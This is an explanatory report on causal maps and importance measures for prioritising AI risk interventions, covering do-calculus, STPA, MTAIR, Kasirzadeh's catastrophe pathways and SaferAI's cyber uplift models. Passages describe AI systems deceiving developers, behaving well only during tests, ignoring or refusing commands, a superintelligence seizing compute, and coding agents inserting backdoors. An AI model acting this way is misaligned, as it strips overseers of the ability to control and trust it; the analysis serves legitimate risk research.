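In the example, suppose an inspector learns that the testers missed a flaw. This raises the probability that the company was rushing from 50% to 83%, and therefore the probability that its monitoring failed from 30% to 43%. If a saboteur instead makes the tests miss the flaw, the probability that monitoring failed stays at 30%, because the sabotage is not evidence of whether the company was rushing.

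Pearl's *do* notation marks this difference. If someone sets the variable $X_k$ to a value $x_k'$, then for every state in which $X_k$ has that value,

$$\Pr(x_1, \dots, x_n \mid do(X_k = x_k')) = \prod_{i \ne k} \Pr(x_i \mid pa_i)$$

and every other state has a probability of 0. This is the *truncated factorisation*. The table for $X_k$ drops out because the intervention has replaced the usual causes of $X_k$. All the other tables stay the same. On the diagram, the analyst erases the arrows into $X_k$ and keeps the arrows out of it.

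The formula shows why something correlated with harm can be useless as a control point. Suppose half of all AI companies rush. A company that rushes has an 80% chance of publishing its safety report late and a 10% chance of a serious incident. For the others, the chances are 20% and 2%. Assume also that the reports have no effect on incidents. Companies with late reports then have incidents 8.4% of the time, compared with 3.6% for companies with punctual ones. A regulator who saw these figures might well require punctual reports, which would not reduce incidents because the difference comes from rushing.

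The requirement would achieve nothing:

$$\Pr(\text{incident} \mid \text{on time}) = 0.2 \times 10\% + 0.8 \times 2\% = 3.6\%$$

$$\Pr(\text{incident} \mid do(\text{on time})) = 0.5 \times 10\% + 0.5 \times 2\% = 6\%$$

Only 20% of companies that choose to be punctual are rushing. If the law makes every company punctual, half of them are rushing, and the incident rate stays at 6%. Rushing is a *confounder*, a common cause that makes late reports and incidents go together even though neither affects the other. Ending the rush would reduce the rate to 2%. Inspectors could still use late reports to decide which companies to visit, until the law made every report punctual.

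All this assumes that reports don't affect incidents. If outside researchers read the reports and catch flaws before release, the map needs an arrow from reports to incidents, and the law would prevent some incidents. The analyst can't tell which map is correct from figures on lateness and incidents alone. The analyst could compare companies that rush equally, which requires some measure of rushing, or look for a case where a deadline changed for unrelated reasons. No such comparisons are possible for catastrophes that have never happened, so those arrows rest mostly on argument and on evidence about individual steps.

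The formula also assumes that the intervention changes only its target. If companies met the reporting deadline by taking staff away from testing, the law would affect incidents by another path, which the map should include.

### Influence diagrams

Besides its decision and chance nodes, an influence diagram has a *value node*, which represents whatever the user wants to maximise or minimise. An arrow from a variable into the value node means that the outcome depends on that variable. An arrow into a decision node instead means that the decision-maker will know the variable before choosing.

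Suppose a regulator can delay a model that has a 10% chance of being dangerous. Releasing a dangerous model costs 100 units of harm. A delay long enough to fix any danger costs 15. Without further information, releasing the model has an expected cost of 10, so the regulator should release it. Now add a test that flags 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, with an arrow from the test to the decision. The test flags 17% of models, and nearly half of those are dangerous, so the regulator should delay them and release the rest. The expected cost falls to

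$$0.17 \times 15 + 0.02 \times 100 = 4.55$$

The test is therefore worth up to 5.45 units, even though running it makes no model safer. If the results came after the release, the arrow would be missing and the test would be worth nothing for this decision. An influence diagram suits cases where the user has a definite set of options and the best one depends on what they can find out first. It is less useful when nobody yet understands how the risk arises.

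### Causal loop diagrams

Causal loop diagrams can contain loops, unlike Bayesian networks and standard influence diagrams. Each arrow has a plus sign if an increase in the first variable pushes the second up, and a minus sign if it pushes the second down. A loop with an even number of minus signs is *reinforcing*, which means a change in one variable feeds back to push that variable further in the same direction. A loop with an odd number is *balancing*, which means the change feeds back to push the variable the other way.

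The AI race is a reinforcing loop. One company shortens its tests, its rival feels threatened and shortens its own, and the first company feels more pressure. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes another, in which a government uses AI to watch its citizens, the citizens resist, and the government responds with more surveillance. Her example of a balancing loop is predators whose numbers fall when prey becomes scarce. In AI, incidents might lead to tighter rules and so to fewer risky releases. That loop would be a protective factor, but if the rules took three years to arrive, a catastrophe could happen first.

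The strength of a loop can matter more than whatever set it off. Suppose each trip around the race loop returns a fraction $g$ of the original change, with $g$ below 1. The total change is then

$$\text{first change} \times (1 + g + g^2 + \cdots) = \frac{\text{first change}}{1-g}$$

If a company cuts its testing by 10 days and $g$ is one half, its cuts eventually total 20 days. If the two companies agree to share their testing schedules and this reduces $g$ to one quarter, the total is about 13 days. The agreement reduces the effect of every later shock by a third, whatever its source. If $g$ is 1 or more, the cuts continue until something outside the loop stops them.

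A causal loop diagram suits problems where the parties keep reacting to one another and the analyst wants to find where to weaken the cycle. It gives no probabilities. To estimate them, the analyst can build a simulation, or unroll the loop in time so that one party's rush this year affects its rival's rush next year. The unrolled version has no loops, so it can be a Bayesian network, but it needs a new set of nodes for every period.

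### Control structures and unsafe control actions

Some accidents happen even though every part works as designed. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson developed STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) for such cases. It treats safety as keeping a system within limits, and an accident as a failure of control. Its accompanying hazard analysis method is STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis).

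The basic diagram is a loop with four parts. A *controller* sends commands through an *actuator* to a *controlled process*, and a *sensor* sends information back to the controller. The controller has a *control algorithm*, the rules that determine its commands, and a *process model*, its representation of the controlled process. When the controller is a person, the process model is that person's understanding of the system. Each arrow in the diagram represents a command or feedback, not necessarily a cause of harm.

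The analyst lists the losses to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them, draws the control structure, and then looks for unsafe control actions. There are four kinds:

- the controller doesn't act when it should
- it acts when it shouldn't
- it acts too early, too late or in the wrong order
- it keeps acting for too long or stops too soon

Finally, the analyst works out how each could happen, along with cases where the controller gives the right command but nobody carries it out. Touzet and colleagues sketch an example in which an automated filter approves a request for a biological laboratory protocol because the user has disguised it, and the human who could overrule the filter responds too late. A fault tree might list only the filter's failure. An analyst using STPA would also ask why the human was slow, and whether they could have known there was anything to overrule.

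*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI Systems* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) uses the method to classify what could lead people to lose control of a system that contains AI. (This is Steve Barrett, not the Barrett who wrote with Baum.) It goes through the control loop part by part for a simple case, in which people control such a system and it is already in operation.

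| Part of the loop | Causal factors | Characteristics of AI that contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Control algorithm | Safety limits are missing, vague or out of date; people relax them too soon; people depend on the AI too much to switch it off; people react too slowly | AI develops faster than regulation; it is valuable; it processes information faster than people |
| Process model | People are wrong about the AI's goals or abilities; they don't realise it behaves well only during tests; they miss a change in its surroundings | Misaligned goals; deception; awareness of its own situation; changes through updates |
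| Controlled process | The AI ignores some or all commands because it has other goals, or ranks its goals differently | Agency; deception; goals that are useful for many other goals |
| Actuators, sensors and delays | Commands or feedback are wrong, missing or late; the AI treats a genuine controller as an impostor | Inscrutability; autonomy |

Several of these factors call for different remedies even when the failure looks the same. An operator may leave a dangerous system running because nobody wrote a rule for switching it off, because the operator thinks it is safe, or because switching it off would cost the company too much money. Better monitoring could help if the operator wrongly thinks the system is safe, but would do little in the other two cases. The classification also includes overestimating an AI, which can lead people to give it a job it can't do. In one scenario, the AI understands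 the system better than its controllers do and refuses a command because obeying would be dangerous. People have still lost control, although the refusal might prevent the immediate harm.

To try out the classification, Barrett and colleagues imagined an intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to read suspects' chats and flag bomb plots. The loss is a bomb going off in a crowded place, and the hazard is a plot that nobody has identified. Human controllers check samples of what the agent flags and doesn't flag. In one scenario, they miscalculate its error rate and then adjust the agent wrongly or not at all. In another, they add a keyword to its instructions and, because they don't understand its inner workings, make it less accurate overall. Barrett and colleagues found the framework straightforward to apply, but they were testing their own method on an invented system and didn't compare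 it with other methods. They also cite Simon Mylius, who applied STPA to an AI coding agent that might insert backdoors into software and concluded that STPA can identify causes that less structured methods may miss.

The approach also covers slow decline. Barrett and colleagues recount Leveson's observation that control systems often degrade because organisations grow complacent after a period without accidents, or because the system changes and operators' beliefs about it become outdated. The weaknesses build up until some event exposes several at once. Investigators then tend to fix whatever triggered the accident, while Leveson would have them fix the organisation that let its controls decay. Regular audits and a review of every significant change help guard against this decay. If an organisation stops carrying them out, that can also serve as an early warning, because its controls have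 already begun to decay.

STPA suits someone who runs or regulates a particular system and can change its procedures. It gives no probabilities, so a foundation can't use it to judge whether a better off switch is worth more than DNA screening. Barrett and colleagues left out systems with several AI agents, AIs that improve themselves, and cases where no single controller exists, so their analysis doesn't cover an AI race. They also didn't analyse regulators or management as controllers in their own right, and they leave open whether the framework applies to superintelligence. They suggest that if no workable control structure exists for some very advanced AI, drawing the diagram could still help its designers realise that they shouldn't build it.

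### Current AI as a cause of other risks

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* contains one of the earlier maps of how AI might raise existential risks other than its own. It starts with AI that exists or is clearly on the way, passes through relations between states, companies and citizens and through the information people receive, and ends at six sources of existential risk: nuclear weapons, biology, the environment, nature, unaligned artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI at human level) and a stable repressive regime. An arrow means that one thing causes or contributes to another. These are its main links:

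| From | Through | To |
|---|---|---|
| Tension between states | An AI arms race | Unaligned AGI; fewer resources for other dangers |
| Tension between states | A great-power war | Nuclear and biological risks |
| Current AI | Deliberate misuse | Biological risks; disinformation on social media |
| Social media | Changes in collective behaviour | Worse political decisions; biological and environmental risks |
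| Relations between states and companies | Lobbying and regulation | Worse political decisions |
| Relations between states and citizens | AI surveillance | A stable repressive regime |
| Current AI | Emissions from training large models | Environmental risks |

One causal path runs from social media to biological risk. Recommendation algorithms favour content that holds people's attention, and false or divisive content often does. In a pandemic, that can erode trust in health authorities, so fewer people accept vaccines or quarantine, and more die of the disease. AI weakens the response here without creating the pathogen. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen cite misinformation about COVID-19 as evidence for part of this path. They also include a path in which AI helps somebody design a pathogen, which they call speculative.

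They tentatively judge tension between states particularly important to study because it acts on five of the six sources of risk. AI's effect on relations between states and citizens seems of less concern to them because it leads only to the repressive regime. They stress that such comparisons are speculative at best without numbers.

There are good reasons for that caution. In the table, tension between states links directly to only three of the six sources. The other two counted presumably come from the diversion of resources, a general factor that could weaken the response to anything. But worse political decisions are also a general factor, and both social media and corporate lobbying lead to them. If an analyst traced the effects of every general factor, state tensions might no longer rank above social media. The count also treats every arrow as equal. On Ord's figures, the risk from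 unaligned AI is roughly a thousand times that from all natural dangers together, so a weak arrow to unaligned AI could matter far more than a strong arrow to natural dangers.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen also deliberately say little about how AI might reduce existential risks, for example by improving the response to a pandemic. Their map can therefore suggest where AI might do damage, but a decision-maker can't use it to tell whether a particular use of AI increases existential risk on balance.

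### Decisive and accumulative catastrophes

Kasirzadeh argues that the causal path to an AI catastrophe should affect how governments respond. In a *decisive* catastrophe, a superintelligent AI causes an abrupt event that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. In an *accumulative* one, many smaller disruptions weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse it can't recover from. An arrow on her diagrams means that a disturbance in one part of the world causes trouble in another.

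Her decisive pathway starts from one source, a superintelligence with a harmful goal. The superintelligence gains computing power, which makes it better at gaining more, and it spreads through the economy, infrastructure and politics without effective resistance. In a causal loop diagram of this pathway, reinforcing loops dominate and balancing loops are missing.

The accumulative pathway has many sources. Kasirzadeh illustrates it with a fictional world in 2040, where AI-generated propaganda has made public debate nearly impossible, household devices are open to hackers, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. None of this is an existential catastrophe, but then an AI-driven cyber attack hits power grids on three continents. Blackouts crash markets that were already unstable, people who no longer trust official information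 riot, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. A healthier society might have recovered from the same attack after a week of severe disruption.

She recommends combining two approaches. The first, for decisive risks, is centralised control modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, with international monitoring of advanced AI, strict rules for its development and a coordinated emergency response. The second, for accumulative risks, is a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole system.

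This difference affects which control points to choose. If a superintelligence is the only source of risk, preventing its creation removes all of it. If ten equally likely triggers could each cause a fragile society to collapse, preventing one removes at most about a tenth of the risk, while halving the chance that each trigger leads to collapse removes half. On an accumulative map, reserve power, reliable news and a financial system that can absorb losses may therefore be better control points than measures against any one attack, though they would do little against a superintelligence that could overwhelm them all.

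One objection Kasirzadeh considers is that an accumulative collapse might not be existential, since civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and cites how COVID-19 spread from one region to disrupt economies everywhere. The example supports the claim that trouble can spread quickly, but it is much weaker support for the claim that recovery would be impossible, because the world economy recovered from the pandemic. A foundation that cares about permanent loss would need a separate arrow on its causal map from collapse to failed recovery, with its own evidence.

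The other objection is that nobody can track so many interacting causes. Kasirzadeh sees this complexity as an advantage because it is more realistic and can guide monitoring, but she concedes that researchers don't yet know how the feedback loops interact or which warning signs would show that a threshold is near. She recommends simulations as the next step. Until they exist, her scenario is a reason to look for shared causes but can't show how much risk they add.

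### A map of disagreements

*Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)* (Manheim, 2021) introduced the MTAIR project, an attempt to map the main hypotheses in debates about catastrophic risk from AI, along with the *cruxes*, the points the disagreements depend on. The project grew out of a diagram that Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah drew in 2019. Its summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), begins with analogies and general beliefs about intelligence. It then covers how people might build high-level machine intelligence, how quickly that intelligence might improve, whether training could produce systems with goals of their own, how safety research could help, and finally how things could go wrong.

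In one causal chain, whether advanced AI will behave like an agent that pursues goals affects whether it would try to modify itself or design a successor. Whether it would try and whether it could succeed both affect the likelihood of a very fast takeoff, and therefore of a catastrophe. People disagree about whether AI will pursue goals and, separately, about whether it could succeed at modifying itself or designing a successor. Two researchers with very different estimates of the final risk can go back along the chain to find where they disagree.

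Safety research programmes, or *agendas*, can affect the outcomes through two routes to a safe system. Researchers might align the AI before deployment, by specifying the right goal and making sure that training produces it. Or they might correct it as they go, if they can build it to accept correction. An agenda can make one or both routes more likely to succeed, and if both fail, the result is misaligned AI. Both routes can fail for the same reason. An AI that deceives its developers could pass the alignment tests and also hide the need for correction, so an agenda on detecting deception might help with both.

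*Modeling Failure Modes of High-Level Machine Intelligence*, by Cottier, Eth and Martin, describes the failure modes as the model's main outputs. People would ultimately use them to see how earlier parts of the model affect the risk and to guide decisions. The project also planned to add experts' probability estimates, but most of that work was still to be done in 2021. The summary report describes an initial software version that can take such estimates.

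An arrow on the MTAIR map means that learning about one node should change the probability someone assigns to another. Some arrows are also causal, but the modellers caution that the map as a whole is not a causal model. For example, how suddenly human abilities grew during evolution may be evidence about how suddenly AI will improve, but nobody can change that history to reduce AI risk. Other links are purely logical. If either of two routes is enough to make a system safe, then the system is unsafe only when both fail.

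Confusing these meanings can lead funders to support the wrong work. A foundation might see that its estimate of the risk is very sensitive to the evidence from evolution and decide to fund research on it. That research could be worth funding if the answer would change which safety work the foundation supports next. If every plausible answer led to the same grants, the research would reduce the foundation's uncertainty but not the risk. Work on building AI that accepts correction acts on a causal arrow, so it could reduce the risk whether or not anyone's estimate changes.

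Some evidence suggests that much of the disagreement about AI risk is over causal structure. *Why They Disagree* (2025) classifies the points of divergence in 7,477 pairs from the debate about existential risk from AI. Differences over causal models made up about 37% of the divergences, compared with the 29% expected from how often such premises appear. Differences over facts made up about 19%, compared with an expected 39%. These figures depend on how the study sorted the premises, and a causal claim can be hard to separate from a forecast. Still, they suggest that an analyst who gathers better facts but fits them into one fixed diagram could miss much of what people disagree about. When two experts disagree about an arrow, it makes sense to keep both versions of the map and check whether they lead to different choices of control points.

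## Ranking control points, compared with controlling factors one at a time

Once a map has arrows and probabilities, the analyst can calculate how much each change would lower the total risk and rank the control points by that amount. There are several ways to do this, and they can rank the same control points differently. Most come from reliability engineering, where an *importance measure* is a number for how much one component matters to the failure of a whole system.

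### Importance measures

Let $Q$ be the probability of the harm and $q_i$ the probability of event $i$ on the map. *Birnbaum importance*, which Z. W. Birnbaum proposed in 1969, is the rate at which $Q$ changes when $q_i$ changes and all the other probabilities stay the same. If the events are independent, this rate is constant, so it equals the difference between the risk when the event is certain and the risk when it is impossible:

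$$I_B(i) = \frac{\partial Q}{\partial q_i} = Q_{i=1} - Q_{i=0}$$

Rausand's *Component Importance* shows that this is also the probability that event $i$ is critical, meaning that everything else has turned out so that the harm happens if and only if the event does. An event's Birnbaum importance therefore doesn't depend on how likely the event is.

*Risk reduction worth* (RRW) is how many times smaller the risk would be if the event never happened. *Risk achievement worth* (RAW) is how many times greater the risk would be if the event were certain:

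$$\text{RRW}(i) = \frac{Q}{Q_{i=0}} \qquad\qquad \text{RAW}(i) = \frac{Q_{i=1}}{Q}$$

An event's *Fussell-Vesely importance* is the probability that at least one minimal cut set containing it has occurred, given that the harm has occurred. According to *A Hybrid Real-Time Framework for Efficient Fussell-Vesely Importance Evaluation* (2024), it is the measure analysts use most often with fault trees.

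The made-up fault tree for an engineered pandemic, which had a total risk of 9.4%, gives these values:

| Event | Probability | Birnbaum | Fussell-Vesely | RRW | RAW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thieves steal the weights | 10% | 0.27 | 36% | 1.4 | 3.6 |
| The group bypasses the public model's safeguards | 20% | 0.30 | 71% | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| A supplier fails to screen the DNA order | 30% | 0.27 | 90% | 6.7 | 3.0 |
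| The group can make its own DNA | 5% | 0.20 | 15% | 1.1 | 3.0 |

Bypassed safeguards have the highest Birnbaum importance, because each percentage point off their probability removes 0.30 points of total risk. Failed screening has the highest RRW, because perfect screening would bring the risk down from 9.4% to 1.4%. A point off either probability removes about the same amount of risk, but screening fails more often, so there are more points to remove. The foundation should use Birnbaum importance if a grant could take one percentage point off any of the four probabilities, and RRW if it could eliminate any one event completely.

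*Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications* (Vesely, Davis and colleagues, 1983) recommends RRW for choosing improvements and RAW for deciding which existing features most need upkeep. An AI company that has to cut staff would want to know the RAW of each protection it already has. In this tree, letting either the safeguards or the security around the weights lapse completely would multiply the risk by 3.6.

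Definitions vary between authors, which can cause mistakes, as Rausand warns. *Analyzing system changes with importance measure pairs* (Laitonen and Niemelä, 2014) converts between two of the measures with the formula $\text{RRW} = 1/(1-\text{FV})$. This works if FV means the fraction by which the risk would fall without the event, which is 85% for failed screening. It doesn't work for the cut-set definition above, which gives 90%. The difference comes from cases where the supplier fails to screen the order and the group could also have made its own DNA. In those cases, failed screening is part of a complete cut set, but better screening would not have prevented the harm.

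The choice of measure can reverse the whole ranking. *Component Importance Based on Dependence Measures* (2016) gives the example of a system that works as long as at least two of its three components work. When the components have reliabilities of 10%, 20% and 30%, Birnbaum importance and a measure based on covariance rank them in opposite orders.

The most useful of Rausand's measures for choosing interventions is probably the *credible improvement potential*, which is how far the risk would fall if a component became as good as it realistically could, rather than perfect. In the notation used here, this is $Q$ minus the value of $Q$ after an achievable change to $q_i$. Dividing it by the effort gives the leverage.

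### Why centrality doesn't measure leverage

When a map has no numbers, people may rank factors by their position on the diagram. Network researchers do this with *centrality* scores. Degree centrality counts a node's connections. Betweenness centrality is high for nodes that lie on many of the shortest paths between other nodes, and eigenvector centrality is high for nodes whose neighbours also score highly. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's observation that tension between states acts on five of six sources of existential risk is an informal score of this kind.

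Hundreds of centrality measures exist, and researchers propose more than forty new ones a year. *Zoo of Centralities* (2025), an encyclopedia of them, concludes that no single measure captures importance in every network and that researchers have systematically validated only a limited number. Reliability engineers also have measures that depend only on a component's position in the system. *A variance-based importance index for systems with dependent components* (2024) reports that Birnbaum classed these separately from measures that also use each component's reliability.

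A node's position in a causal map can't by itself show how much leverage it offers, because the arrows don't show how strong the effects are. *Making root cause analysis feasible for large code bases* (2018) describes the same problem in a graph of the variables in a climate model's code, where linear and exponential relationships look identical. The paper still uses eigenvector centrality, but to find variables that a bug would probably affect and check them for symptoms. A node with many incoming effects can be a good place to monitor without being a good place to intervene. The paper also notes that eigenvector centrality favours hubs, the nodes with the most connections.

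Standard centrality scores also don't measure whether anyone can change a factor. A score that identifies the most influential node may still not identify the best group of nodes. *Performances and Correlations of Centrality Measures in Complex Networks* (2025) tests centrality measures on a model of infection spread, and treats finding the most influential node and the most influential set as separate tasks. Centrality can still help an analyst decide which parts of a large diagram to estimate first, but the analyst still has to make the estimates.

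### A worked example

In this invented example, competitive pressure on an AI company has a 50% chance of being high. High pressure makes the company more likely to have weak safeguards against misuse and weak testing for misaligned goals. A misuse catastrophe requires weak safeguards and a capable attacker, and there is a 10% chance that such an attacker exists. A loss-of-control catastrophe requires weak testing and a misaligned system, and there is a 20% chance that the system is misaligned. Everything else is independent once the level of pressure is known.

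| | High pressure | Low pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Weak safeguards | 60% | 20% |
| Weak testing | 50% | 10% |
| Misuse catastrophe | 6% | 2% |
| Loss-of-control catastrophe | 10% | 2% |
| At least one catastrophe | 15.4% | 3.96% |

The last row uses the formula for an OR gate, so under high pressure the risk is $1 - 0.94 \times 0.90 = 15.4\%$. The total risk is the average of the two columns:

$$0.5 \times 15.4\% + 0.5 \times 3.96\% = 9.68\%$$

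The analyst can now set each factor in turn and recalculate. Removing pressure means setting the probability of low pressure to 1, and halving weak testing means halving its probability in both columns.

| Factor | Risk if removed | Reduction | Risk if halved | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive pressure | 3.96% | 59% | 6.82% | 29.5% |
| Weak testing | 4.00% | 59% | 6.84% | 29.3% |
| Weak safeguards | 6.00% | 38% | 7.84% | 19.0% |
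| All three | 0% | 100% | 3.46% | 64.3% |

As with Ord's measure, the reductions from removing each factor alone can't be added up. Here they total 156%. The same mistake is harder to notice when each factor is halved, because the reductions total a plausible 78%. An analyst who added them would expect a remaining risk of 2.1%, but the true figure is about 3.5%. Pressure does harm only by weakening testing and safeguards, so easing it achieves less once the company has improved those.

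Not every pair of measures overlaps like this. Halving weak testing and weak safeguards together reduces the risk by 49.2%, slightly more than the sum of their separate effects, 48.3%. This is because both catastrophes sometimes happen in the same case, where preventing only one doesn't prevent the harm. The difference is small here because such cases are rare, but it would be larger if both catastrophes were likely.

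The example also shows that an upstream factor isn't automatically the better target. Pressure contributes to both catastrophes and weak testing to only one, yet removing either has almost the same effect. A company under low pressure still has weak safeguards 20% of the time and weak testing 10% of the time, so a 3.96% risk remains after removing pressure. If weak testing occurred 30% of the time under low pressure instead of 10%, the diagram would be the same, but removing pressure would reduce the total risk by only 32%, compared with 66% for removing weak testing.

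However, pressure might also affect something the map leaves out. If it made war between states more likely, adding that scenario would raise the value of easing pressure but not of better testing. An upstream factor deserves priority when it strongly affects many scenarios, those effects explain most of the downstream failures, and someone can change it.

The reductions in the table come from *setting* the factors, in Pearl's sense, not from comparing companies. Companies with strong testing face a risk of 3.4%, but if a regulator made every company's testing strong, the risk would be 4.0%. The two figures differ because pressure is a confounder, as rushing was in the example of late safety reports. An analyst who used the first figure would credit testing with a reduction of 65% instead of 59%. Rausand points out that the derivative that defines Birnbaum importance assumes independent components,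 so it can't be used when they have common causes of failure. Because factors on the map share causes, the analyst needs the effect of setting each one.

### Dividing the credit

When several changes are made together, *Shapley attribution*, a method from cooperative game theory, divides the total reduction in risk among them. The analyst imagines making the changes one after another, records how far each lowers the risk at its turn, and averages each change's results over every possible order. Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Strip (1981) related game-theoretic values to reliability measures in *On the Relation of Various Reliability Measures to Each Other*, a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. *Operation comfort vs. the importance of system components* (2021) describes a more recent use of Shapley's idea for components that wear out.

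In the worked example, halving the pressure removes 2.86 percentage points of risk if it is the first of the three changes, but only 1.47 points if it is the last. Its average over all six possible orders is 2.17 points, compared with 2.40 for weak testing and 1.65 for weak safeguards. These averages add up to the 6.22 points that the three changes remove together. Testing ranks above pressure by this measure, although it ranked just below pressure when the analyst changed one factor at a time.

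These Shapley shares add up correctly, but they don't show the effect of dropping one item from the package. Dropping the measure against pressure would raise the risk by 1.47 points, not by its Shapley share of 2.17. A foundation deciding whether to cancel one of its three grants needs the 1.47 figure. Shapley shares are more useful for explaining a change that has already happened, such as why AI has made an attack more likely to succeed.

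### When a separate ranking is good enough

Let $F(A)$ be the fall in total risk from carrying out a set of measures $A$. To rank measures separately, the analyst calculates $F$ for each one alone and chooses from the top. Suppose for now that all measures cost the same. If the decision-maker can carry out only one, the top one is the right choice even if there are interactions, provided that the analyst calculates each measure's effect on the whole map with everything else as it is now.

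If the decision-maker can carry out several, the separate ranking still works when there are no interactions, so that the effects simply add up:

$$F(A) = \sum_{i \in A} F(\{i\})$$

Ranking measures by their separate effects also works if each one multiplies the risk by a fixed fraction, whatever else is in place. Suppose a harm requires a single chain of steps, and each measure acts on a different step. If one measure halves the risk and another cuts it by a quarter, together they leave three-eighths of it. Adding 50% and 25% would overstate the reduction, but the best pair is still the two measures with the largest separate effects.

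When factors share causes, ranking them separately can lead to the wrong choice of which ones to remove together. Suppose the regulator in the worked example can eliminate two of the three factors. Pressure and weak testing rank highest when each factor is assessed separately, but removing both leaves a risk of 2%, all of it from misuse by attackers who get past weak safeguards at companies under low pressure. Removing weak testing and weak safeguards would leave no risk on this map, even though pressure ranked first and weak safeguards ranked last.

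Recalculating after each choice doesn't fix this. Pressure has a very slight lead, so the regulator would remove it first, and the risk would then be 2% whichever factor it removed second. The analyst has to compare whole sets, which is easy when the sets are small, because 20 possible measures make only 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Comparing combinations of every size would mean checking more than a million.

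Ranking measures separately also fails when attackers have alternative routes. Suppose thieves can copy a model's weights through either of two network connections, and each would certainly work. Closing one achieves nothing because the thieves use the other. An analyst who scored each closure on its own would give both a zero, even though closing both connections would prevent the theft.

Measures that work only together have the same problem. A monitoring system can detect misuse, but stopping it also takes a team that can suspend the user's account, and that team relies on the monitoring system to learn of the misuse. A foundation that judged proposals for the two separately would reject both, because neither prevents misuse on its own.

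*Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000), a letter from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to the chairman of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes this limitation in nuclear regulation. It warns that a group of components can be significant for risk even if none of its members is. Plant operators were using importance measures to sort components into categories that would determine how strictly the rules applied to each. In some applications, a component counted as highly significant if its Fussell-Vesely importance was above 0.005 and its RAW was above 2. Other applications used different thresholds, and the committee observed that nobody knew how these choices related to the risk of an accident.

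The committee preferred to calculate how each option would affect the total risk, for example the yearly frequency of reactor core damage. It accepted importance measures where that effect is hard to calculate, as with special requirements for individual parts. Even then, it wanted the experts who made the decision to see the results of alternative methods. This advice applies well to AI, where an importance score can shorten a long list before the analyst compares the leading combinations on the full map.

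The ordinary risk register, with one row per danger, does surprisingly well on the worked example. It would list loss of control at 6% and misuse at 4%. A manager working down the list would improve testing first and then safeguards, which happens to be the best pair. If the manager could only halve the two weaknesses, the risk would be 4.92%, almost the same as the 4.91% from halving pressure and weak testing.

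The register has no row for competitive pressure, so the manager would probably never consider an agreement between companies, even if it could halve that pressure for a tenth of the price of better testing. A map is therefore most worth drawing when a cheap measure might act on a shared cause, or when several measures depend on one another. The register is usually enough for a company with one obvious weakness and the money to fix it.

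### Bottlenecks and drivers of uplift in cyber attacks

SaferAI used some of these methods in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), which models nine types of cyber attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. The researchers based the risk without AI on historical data and case studies, which cybersecurity experts reviewed, and had human experts or language models estimate the effect of AI. Each model calculates the expected yearly damage by multiplying four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. The researchers compared a baseline without useful AI with two levels of AI: the best available in late 2025, which newer systems have since overtaken, and a hypothetical AI that could solve every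 task on two hacking benchmarks.

*Uplift* is the increase in a risk factor, or in total risk, that the use of AI brings. To find out what drove it, Murray and colleagues calculated Shapley values on the logarithm of the risk. If $B_i$ is the value of factor $i$ without AI and $U_i$ its value with AI, then

$$\log \frac{\text{risk with AI}}{\text{risk without AI}} = \sum_i \log \frac{U_i}{B_i}$$

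Logarithms turn the product into a sum, so each factor adds the same amount whatever order the changes come in. The Shapley value of factor $i$ therefore needs no averaging over orders and equals $\log(U_i/B_i)$. They then divided each value by the sum of all the absolute values to get a percentage. A factor that doubled gets the same credit whether it went from 1% to 2% or from 40% to 80%.

In the models, total risk was higher with late-2025 AI in seven of the nine scenarios. None of the four factors was the main driver in every scenario. A factor that accounted for much of the uplift in one scenario could be insignificant in another, or even reduce the risk. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest driver. With the hypothetical AI, fewer factors had extreme shares of the uplift.

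Murray and colleagues then broke the probability of success down into *tactics*, the objectives an attacker has to achieve along the way. Five of these accounted for more of the uplift than the others:

- initial access, or getting into the target's network
- execution, or running malicious code there
- privilege escalation, or gaining permissions that the attacker shouldn't have
- lateral movement, or getting from one machine to others
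- impact, the final damage, such as encrypting the victim's files

Initial access was among the most important tactics in many scenarios, but in some it had a negative value, which would mean that late-2025 AI made attackers worse at breaking in. This is doubtful, partly because human experts estimated AI's effects for only one scenario, and language models playing experts estimated the other eight. The models' answers sometimes included the argument that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. Their ranges also tended to be narrower and more symmetric than the baseline's, which alone could lower the average. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions but think the results can help with relative judgements, such as which risks to prioritise. That seems optimistic when even the direction of an effect may come from how a language model's estimates represent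 uncertainty.

The scenario with human estimates is a better basis for comparing stages. Nine cybersecurity experts considered a moderately capable criminal group that attacks small firms with ransomware, which locks up a victim's files until the victim pays. For this scenario, SaferAI also calculated a bottleneck score, which shows where attackers are most likely to fail. If $p_t$ is the probability of success at tactic $t$, given success at the previous ones, the score is

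$$b_t = \frac{-\log p_t}{\sum_s -\log p_s}$$

A tactic that always succeeds scores zero, and the scores for one attack add up to 1. SaferAI's results for the three tactics that changed most clearly were:

| Tactic | Without AI | Late-2025 AI | AI that solves both benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privilege escalation | A bigger bottleneck than lateral movement | A smaller bottleneck than lateral movement; the main driver of uplift | Comparatively harder again; shares the uplift with other tactics |
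| Lateral movement | A smaller bottleneck than privilege escalation | A bigger bottleneck than privilege escalation; adds little uplift | Comparatively harder; now contributes to the uplift |
| Initial access | The second-biggest bottleneck | The second-biggest bottleneck | Less important as a bottleneck |

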